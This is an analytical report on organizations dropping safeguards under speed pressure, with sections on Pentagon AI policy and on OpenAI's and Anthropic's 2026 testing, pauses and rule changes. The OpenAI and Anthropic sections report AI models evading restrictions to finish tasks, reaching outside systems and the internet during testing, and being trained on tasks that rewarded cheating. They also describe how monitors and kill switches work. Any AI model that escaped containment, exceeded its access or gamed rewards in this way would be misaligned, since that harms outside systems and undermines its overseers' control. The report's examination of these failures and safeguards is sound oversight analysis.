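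- The department must create a team to assess AI models, with a standard framework due by June 2027 and assessments of major AI systems by January 2028.
- A steering committee of senior officials must write a policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.
- The department must develop security standards for AI systems, weighing the cost of slower deployment against the reduction in risk.
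- The department must notify Congress within 30 days if it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and explain why.

The assessment deadlines are long compared with Hegseth's target. A model that reached users in February 2026 could operate for almost two years before the department had to complete its assessment. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful targeting tool used by 50 specialists could be exempt. Systems still in research or testing are excluded too.

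The rule on notifying Congress is also narrow. The autonomous weapons policy requires senior officials to review a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The rule covers those waivers but not the board's waivers of ordinary security, testing or contracting policy.

Congress also supported moving faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it wrote into law reciprocity between services and continuous authorization, which relies on ongoing monitoring instead of a single review. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that a separate section required a review, by August 31, 2026, of how the department secures its AI systems.

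It is unclear how much of this the department has carried out. Kane and Chaudhry say it missed the deadlines to establish a testing sandbox, the evaluation team and a governance committee. But as of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the steering committee existed, and the law does not require the department to announce it.

President Trump reinforced the push for speed on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the memorandum ordered a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. It gave Hegseth 120 days to update purchasing procedures so that the department could bring in the most advanced models quickly. It also required him to revise the autonomous weapons policy within 90 days and review it every year.

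The presidential memo calls for standard testing methods and makes assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. However, Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigns no office or money to this work, while requiring new models to be deployed within a month. Officials therefore have an immediate reason to hurry, but nobody has a comparable duty to finish the tests first.

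### What the board has waived

A search of audits, news coverage and the department's statements found no specific waiver by the Barrier Removal Board. The board may still have granted some, since the memo does not require it to publish them. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing policy barriers but do not identify a requirement that the board waived.

Nobody has publicly documented a military benefit from the board's work either. The department missed the July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status by August, according to Kane and Chaudhry. GenAI.mil had reached 1.7 million users by July, Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). That adoption is impressive, but it doesn't show that users did their jobs better or that the board's waivers were responsible.

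No harm from a waiver has been documented. GAO's findings on the test office likewise concern increased risk, and Defense News notes that they include no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Kane and Chaudhry discuss a US strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, but write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error.

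This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because fewer testers will find fewer faults. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) examined the AI office's governance and purchasing processes, but it came out 14 months before Hegseth's memo, so it could not cover the board.

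## OpenAI's testing, release rules and training pauses

The Pentagon's board can waive only rules that the defense secretary controls. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has more freedom. Apart from some duties under state law, it writes its own rules for testing and releasing its AI models, decides whether it has met them, and can revise them. Employees complained in 2024 and 2025 that it was rushing its safety tests. In 2026 it twice stopped training some of its most capable models to repair its safeguards.

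### Shorter tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into one week. Sources told the newspaper that staff felt pressure to meet a launch date executives had already chosen, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule was tight but said the team had finished the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

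In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

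These press reports rely largely on unnamed sources and don't identify a harm that longer testing would have prevented. OpenAI's reply is also plausible, but automated tests may miss dangers like those the GPT-4 tester described, which took people weeks of exploration to find.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, in the same month. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

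The 2025 revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

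OpenAI's reason was that a rival's release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could still achieve. If criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict limits on ChatGPT may frustrate legitimate users without stopping many crimes.

The condition about overall risk is weak because it becomes easier to meet as standards elsewhere fall. Once one unguarded model is available, a second adds less danger, and a third adds less again. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could truthfully say that its change made little difference, and the least careful company would lower the standard for all of them. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but still permits a large drop. On an invented scale of protection from 0 to 10, a company that normally requires an 8 could fall to 4 if its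 rival was at 3.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether all four conditions are met, and the first requires it to judge a competitor's safeguards, many of which are secret. The promise of a public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced new safeguards in August 2026.

### Warnings before the August pause

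OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small pause that came before the larger ones. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not predicted this behavior. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time, and then restored limited access.

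When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This arrangement lacks separation of duties, because the person who decides whether to continue also wants the task finished.

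In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each run before letting it resume.

### The August pause

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

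Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and the developer's software rewards successful results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other workloads involving Astra. OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first.

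*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI's August changes reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people and programs hold even when they don't need them, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. They also separated risky workloads from the internet so that a single failure would not be enough to connect them.

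OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of advanced models and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI now required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release.

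The system's detectors first inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which also examine the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a good default because it requires a team to stop when it is unsure.

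### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covered. Inference is the computing needed to run a model rather than train it. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the computing power used for all inference. The company did not disclose the share it actually monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

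Experts told Fortune that investigating the July incident had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay probably cost more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to go public, and that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release schedules.

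OpenAI's delay was still fairly short, with five weeks or less between its first public warning and the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was on the market as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. OpenAI may have met a demanding standard in that time, but it set the standard and judged the evidence itself.

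### September 20 to October 1

The second pause followed another containment failure. On September 20, a research agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as relayed in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that.

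The monitoring worked well here, but stopping the agent took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August for dismissing an alarm or pausing the work. The staff may have taken too long to decide, or they may have decided quickly but been unable to act. TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed*, suggests the second explanation. So does OpenAI's later fix, which was a new way to stop models.

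OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It added blocks in two independent layers, so that a mistake in one would not reopen the connection.

Early coverage connected the pause to a different problem. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In its own report, OpenAI ties the pause to the events of September 20. The company may have announced the pause several days after it began, or may have widened it on September 25. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

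The two training pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, although they covered different work.

### The November rules

OpenAI set out its current rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules divide a model's life into three stages and require it to pass a safety review before moving to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
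|--|--|--|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring of all use |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's behavior, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring of all use |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | More safety tests, filters, investigation of suspicious accounts |

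OpenAI is strictest at the research stage because it believes developers cannot yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports three further reasons. Models in research have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, in one case using 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually.

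Three layers now separate a model in training from the internet: a restricted workspace, a virtual machine that isolates the workspace from the host computer, and a barrier around the cluster of computers. OpenAI has its strongest models continually attack these layers to find weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security staff and automatically stops the work.

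For other alarms, a person still has to decide whether to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. If Control Room itself fails, models stop producing output instead of continuing without supervision. This is valuable because it makes the failure hard to ignore. At many organizations, work continues after a monitor fails and nobody notices.

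The 35 seconds do not include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September those steps could have taken most of the two and a half hours. The automatic stop for internet access handles that case, but in less clear-cut cases, the response speed still depends on who is on call and how willing they are to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

A model's access now increases most when it moves from research to staff use, a step OpenAI calls a major change in risk. A model that could not reach the internet in training can then use both the internet and the company's source code. The review before staff use therefore has to catch problems that isolation previously contained. Employees who write code with the model must by default use a tool that checks for risky actions and sends them back to the user.

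OpenAI had proposed a basis for such reviews during the September pause. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies prepare them for regulators. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do. Under the November rules, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

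Most of the people who judge that evidence work for OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can review decisions at each stage and recommend safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's top management may approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outsiders cannot block a release, though third parties test the most capable models beforehand, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident.

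OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and the advisory group settles disagreements. This gives employees who see a problem an approved way to raise it, though company leaders still decide what the public learns.

### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially took the opposite position on pausing. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios.

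By the end of the month, Anthropic had described several pauses of its own. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests run by outside organizations, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It admitted relying largely on one layer of defense when it needed several.

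In the same post, Anthropic admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Some tasks rewarded the model for cheating, and the company's experiments suggest that this kind of training can make a model more likely to do harm to get a good score. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

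In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks and required each one to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in training again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Such conditions make it harder for managers to cut repairs short for an upcoming launch.

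Anthropic acknowledged that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. It had watched some risky tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards.

Some incidents did not involve a misconfigured connection. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model was meant to have internet access in that test. Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

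OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar conclusions in different ways. In August, Anthropic asked outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and said it was following the same practices itself, though it acknowledged that some tests might need a connection. OpenAI's November rule covers frontier training. Such limits make the companies' testing and training somewhat less realistic, since a model that will browse the web for customers may behave differently on an isolated copy of it.

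### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once made a firmer promise than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set safety levels with required protections for increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

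On February 24, 2026, Anthropic announced a rewritten policy that did not include that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The company mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

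Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) loosened some rules but added a safety roadmap, published risk reports and procedures for outside review of those reports. These additions give outsiders more information they can use to criticize the company, though publishing a report does not stop a training run.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. The second view goes too far, since Anthropic did pause risky work a few months after it withdrew its promise to pause in February. But the criticism of that withdrawal is hard to dismiss. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, mainly because competitors keep going. Anthropic cited this competitive pressure as a reason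 to withdraw the promise, even though the promise was supposed to hold under it.

Frequent revisions also make it harder to hold Anthropic to its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Many of the changes between them may have been minor or beneficial, but employees and outsiders have to keep checking which commitments still apply.

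### Can a company bind itself?

The companies have good reasons to want flexible rules. Anthropic argues that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and the events of 2026 support the case for iteration. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were hypothetical. Its rules for High-risk models focused on what happened before release, but the failures that summer occurred during testing and training. A company that fully followed the old rules could have had the same failures. OpenAI had also learned from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

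A rigid rule can also do harm if only careful companies obey it. Suppose one of three leading developers pauses for six months and the other two continue. The pause prevents any accidents the first company would have caused, but its customers and researchers may move to competitors, and the company loses influence over how the industry behaves. Whether the world is safer depends on how much more careful the first company was and how quickly the others would have advanced anyway. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it also favors the choice that earns Anthropic more money, so the company needs better evidence for it than a general appeal to competition.

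The record shows that published rules have some force. OpenAI had to assess whether Astra met the Critical threshold, and it slowed down when it could not rule that out, despite competitive pressure and without a law forcing it to. It might have slowed down after July even without the threshold, especially since several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

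Anthropic paused risky training after deleting its promise to pause, which shows that written commitments are not the only thing that makes a company stop. Incidents, worried employees and public criticism can also lead to a pause, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

Neither company can guarantee alone that it will keep its promise if its leaders sincerely decide the promise no longer makes sense. OpenAI chose which work to pause in August, what evidence would be enough to resume, and when it had that evidence. If it had chosen badly, no one outside the company could have overruled it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document tied to its legal duties, confirms that the company will keep changing the Preparedness Framework as its own practices change.

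Companies also have a stronger case for flexibility when adding safeguards than when removing them. When a new danger appears, a company may have to add a restriction within hours, as OpenAI did in July. Lowering a safeguard because a rival has released something riskier is seldom so urgent, and someone without a stake in the launch would usually have time to examine the reasons.

Both companies now argue that individual restraint is not enough. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.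 Anthropic probably specified "lawful" because competitors that agree to slow down could run into antitrust law. The mechanism would also have to be verifiable because a company that pauses needs to know that its rivals have paused too.

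## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI's leaders write, apply and revise their own safety rules. Treasury officials, by contrast, were carrying out a presidential order, and Capital One's auditors and board could demand fixes. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Who wanted speed | What happened to the safeguard | Who could refuse | Documented harm | Strength of the evidence |
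|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Uber | The self-driving unit, to run more test cars | Switched off Volvo's braking, dropped the second operator, rarely checked the remaining one | The unit's own managers | One death | Strong on the safeguards, weak on deadline pressure |
| Capital One | Executives moving the bank to the cloud, though signs of haste are thin | Never built adequate risk assessment; set up a firewall and permissions badly | Risk department, auditors, board | Theft of about 106 million people's records | Strong on the controls, weak on haste |
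| Treasury | The White House and DOGE | Bypassed normal onboarding | Bureau and Treasury officials, under a presidential order | One unapproved email with payment data; no altered payments found | Strong, from two audits |
| Social Security | Officials linked to DOGE | Accepted a "very high" risk to put live data in a separately run cloud environment | Two senior officials; career staff could only advise | None confirmed from the copy | Moderate: quoted documents, disputed by the agency |
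| Meta | Executives and product teams | Handed most reviews to AI and reduced reviewers' power to delay launches | Mostly the product teams | None | Good on the plan, none on error rates |
| Amazon | Leaders with targets for AI use | Let an AI agent inherit broad permissions and skip a second approval | The agent's operator | A 13-hour outage of one tool; AI's part in the shopping outages is disputed | Mixed: partial admissions and unnamed sources |
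| Pentagon | The defense secretary | Set up a board to waive rules; cut testing staff | The board itself, except on requirements set by law | None | Strong on the orders, none on actual waivers |
| OpenAI | Executives with launch dates, according to staff | Reportedly shortened tests; left some training and testing unmonitored | Company leaders and a board committee | A model's intrusion into another company's systems | Admissions on monitoring, press reports on testing |

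The cases with the most harm have the weakest evidence of haste. The NTSB didn't link its findings on Uber to a deadline, nor did the OCC in its findings on Capital One. Meta and the Pentagon openly chose speed, but nobody has documented harm from their choices. Those choices are recent, and harm may still appear, since the theft at Capital One came four years after its migration began. The table therefore can't show that organizations that hurry more do more damage. It is more useful for testing explanations of how safeguards disappear.

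### Drift toward the edge

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers the best-known explanation. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organization moving around in a space with three edges. The organization goes broke if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid going broke, and staff save effort to avoid being overloaded. Both pressures push the organization toward accidents.

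Safeguards can weaken without anyone intending it. People try small changes to their work and keep the ones that save time. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defense, so a breach of one "has no immediate, visible effect", and how far one person can safely cut back depends on which precautions others have already dropped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in ship design, cargo, scheduling and harbor planning had each made sensible savings, and none of them could see the combined result. He argued that without the particular error that set off such an accident, another would probably have set it off later.

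Uber weakened its safeguards through several separate decisions. It switched off Volvo's braking because of a radar conflict, merged two jobs because a tablet made logging easier, and seldom checked its operators' videos. Each choice had a local reason or made little difference on an ordinary day, but together they left a distracted person as almost the only protection. Amazon's safeguards may have weakened in the same way, if permissions widened and reviewers left gradually, but the available accounts don't include the order of events.

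Five other cases fit the pattern of gradual drift poorly. At the Pentagon, Meta and Social Security, officials or executives made deliberate decisions and put them in writing. At the Treasury, a presidential order changed, within days, who got access. The OCC found that Capital One lacked an effective risk assessment from the beginning, so the bank had no safe starting point in the cloud to drift away from.

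The press reported that OpenAI cut its tests from months to days, which looks like drift, but its training pauses in 2026 were a move in the opposite direction. Rasmussen's model allows for this, since safety campaigns can counter drift. He warned that they work only while someone keeps up the pressure.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any accident looks like drift in hindsight. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the behavior Rasmussen described. This shows that the theory is coherent, but it isn't evidence about real organizations. To test the theory there, researchers would need records of safeguards weakening in organizations that had accidents and in similar ones that didn't.

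### Warnings that become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals between booster segments. It was 36°F at liftoff. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan at first thought "amoral, calculating managers" had broken the rules under pressure to launch.

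The archives changed Vaughan's mind by showing that NASA had followed its own decision procedure consistently. Engineers found problems with the seals after flights and made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as writing that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on.

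This claim is narrower than Rasmussen's because it requires people to have seen repeated signs of trouble and gradually come to regard them as normal. Uber fits again, since its managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and still switched to one operator per car while testing seemed to be going well. The Treasury is a small example, because before DOGE arrived it habitually treated a bureau laptop as proof that its user had signed the rules. Capital One might fit, because its board did not act effectively on some of the auditors' concerns. But the OCC didn't publish what the directors thought, and they may simply have failed to follow up.

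At Social Security, by contrast, staff rated the risk as very high, and an official accepted it in writing. In its memo, the Pentagon also acknowledged a risk and preferred it to delay. These decisions look more like the calculation that Vaughan expected to find at NASA and didn't. Her experience is a reason for caution, though. She had the full records, whereas the public has seen only the parts of the Social Security file that a whistleblower's lawyers chose to quote.

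### When the person in a hurry accepts the risk

A simpler explanation is the conflict of interest that arises when whoever wants a project to go ahead also accepts its risk.

In five of the cases, the same people were, or may have been, responsible to some degree for both deployment and its safeguards. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager. Meta gave product teams the final say on privacy risks in their own launches. The Pentagon official who sets up the waiver board also receives the monthly reports on speed. OpenAI's leaders judge whether the company has met its own rules. At Social Security, the official who accepted the risk may have owned the project, and two of his colleagues with ties to DOGE had requested and approved the data transfer.

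The other three cases show that safeguards can fail even without it. Capital One had a separate risk department, auditors and a board, but the weaknesses still lasted for years. At the Treasury, nobody appears to have weighed the risk of skipping the paperwork, and the bureau staff who missed a signature or granted the wrong access level had nothing obvious to gain. At Amazon, an employee had broader permissions than expected because of an error, not because anyone decided to accept the danger.

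A conflict of interest doesn't guarantee a bad decision either. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep Astra on schedule, and it slowed down.

Still, a conflict of interest is easier to check for than drift or normalization. Those two are hard to recognize until something goes wrong, but anyone with an organization chart can find out who asks for a launch, who accepts its risk and whether they share a boss. The explanations can also apply together, since a conflict of interest helps explain why nobody stops a drift that staff have noticed.

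### Why removing a check looks safe at first

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an organization drops a review that took 2,000 staff hours a year, worth $200,000. Without the review, it has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident each year.

The chance of getting through three years without an incident is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The savings begin in the first month and reach $600,000 by the end of the third year, by which time the manager who dropped the review may have moved to a better job.

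Whether the manager was right to drop the review depends on how much an incident would cost. The average yearly loss is 5 percent of that amount, which equals the yearly savings if an incident costs $4 million. Dropping the review was sensible if an incident would cost $1 million. At $20 million, the organization has an average net loss of $800,000 a year, although it will appear to save money in 19 years out of 20.

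The organization also learns very little from three years without an incident. Suppose its staff first thought that dropping the review was equally likely to be harmless or to create the 5 percent annual risk. After those three years, they should be only about 54 percent confident that it was harmless. Reaching 95 percent would take almost 60 years without an incident. NASA's safe shuttle returns were weak evidence for the same reason. Organizations can learn more from minor failures because they happen more often, which is why Uber's 18 phone violations deserved more attention than its good test results.

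The same arithmetic applies to arguments for keeping a check. Three years with a review in place and nothing going wrong is hardly any evidence that the review works.

### The evidence against approval boards

The main evidence that some checks are useless comes from software. Many organizations require a change-approval board, or a senior manager outside the team, to approve significant releases. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* tested whether requiring this approval helps.

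DORA sorted teams into elite, high, medium and low performers by how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. Respondents whose organizations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals could do harm by slowing releases, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches that fail more often. By contrast, people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

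This agrees with earlier work by some of the same researchers. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported that outside approval had no correlation with the rate of failed changes and called it "worse than having no change approval process at all". Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also associated effective change management with more automation and less rigid approval, though both companies sell automation tools.

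DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about their own organizations at a single point in time, so the study cannot show whether boards cause trouble or whether organizations with fragile systems set up boards. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledged that the sample was probably limited to teams already familiar with the methods it favors. The 2.6 figure also partly reflects the choice of measures, because two of the four are about speed and a board adds waiting time by design. The result on failed changes is more informative because it doesn't have this problem.

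DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service and needs a fix, so the measure would not capture a worker reading records they had no reason to see, or a privacy risk that nobody noticed. DORA also doesn't recommend removing separation of duties. *Streamlining change approval*, its guidance for companies, proposes that a colleague on the same team approve each change, backed by automated tests, and that riskier changes get additional scrutiny. DORA's findings therefore support replacing an approver outside the team with one inside it, but offer little support for letting a product team accept its own privacy risks.

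The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed change records from the banks and other financial firms it regulates to see how they handled technology changes in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major changes and 1.5 percent of emergency changes, which firms make in a hurry. The FCA thought the rate for emergency changes might reflect greater care, though these changes may also be smaller. Either way, speed alone was not associated with more incidents.

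Approval boards appeared to be a weak safeguard in the FCA's review of technology change. They approved more than 90 percent of the major changes, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). But Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA thought boards might act more like "flight control", which would make them useful for coordinating changes more than for judging their quality.

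But the review also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation. This is a correlation too, and firms with long-standing governance probably have other strengths. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that formal oversight is generally wasted effort.

The newest evidence comes from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. This system is separate from Meta's risk reviews of new products. It reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

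These ratios are weaker evidence than they sound because the system accepts only changes that already look safe. In the paper's example, Meta's risk score flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. On those figures, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, whoever reviews it. A fair test would compare the automatic approvals with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues, who all work at Meta, say that their figures are not a causal estimate. Meta also loosened the system's risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. The paper gives only one pooled incident rate, so readers can't tell whether safety declined afterwards.

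At the company that doubled its output with AI, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of reversed changes as human review declined. But they did not compare reviewed with unreviewed changes, so their study cannot isolate the effect of losing a reviewer. It does show that human review delayed AI-written changes, which took about 20 percent longer than others to get from a first human review to merging.

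### Telling a useful check from a useless one

The first thing to find out about a check is whether it ever changes anything. A board that has never rejected or altered a release may be a formality, or it may be so demanding that teams fix their problems before applying. The approval rate alone doesn't show which is true. An organization can test this by submitting a few changes with known faults and counting how many the board catches.

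The reviewer also has to be able to see the problem. DORA warns that board members far removed from a change might not understand its implications. At Social Security, the official who filled in the risk form understood the request well and named specific dangers, but had no power to refuse it. That lack of power is a reason to strengthen a check rather than drop it.

The cases also differ in whether another safeguard would catch the same fault. A second security review of the same Pentagon system adds little, but a performance test can find faults that neither review would. Uber's mistake was to remove Volvo's braking when its own software could not do the same job. Rasmussen's point about layers applies here, because an absence of incidents doesn't show that the remaining layers work. An organization has to test them before removing one.

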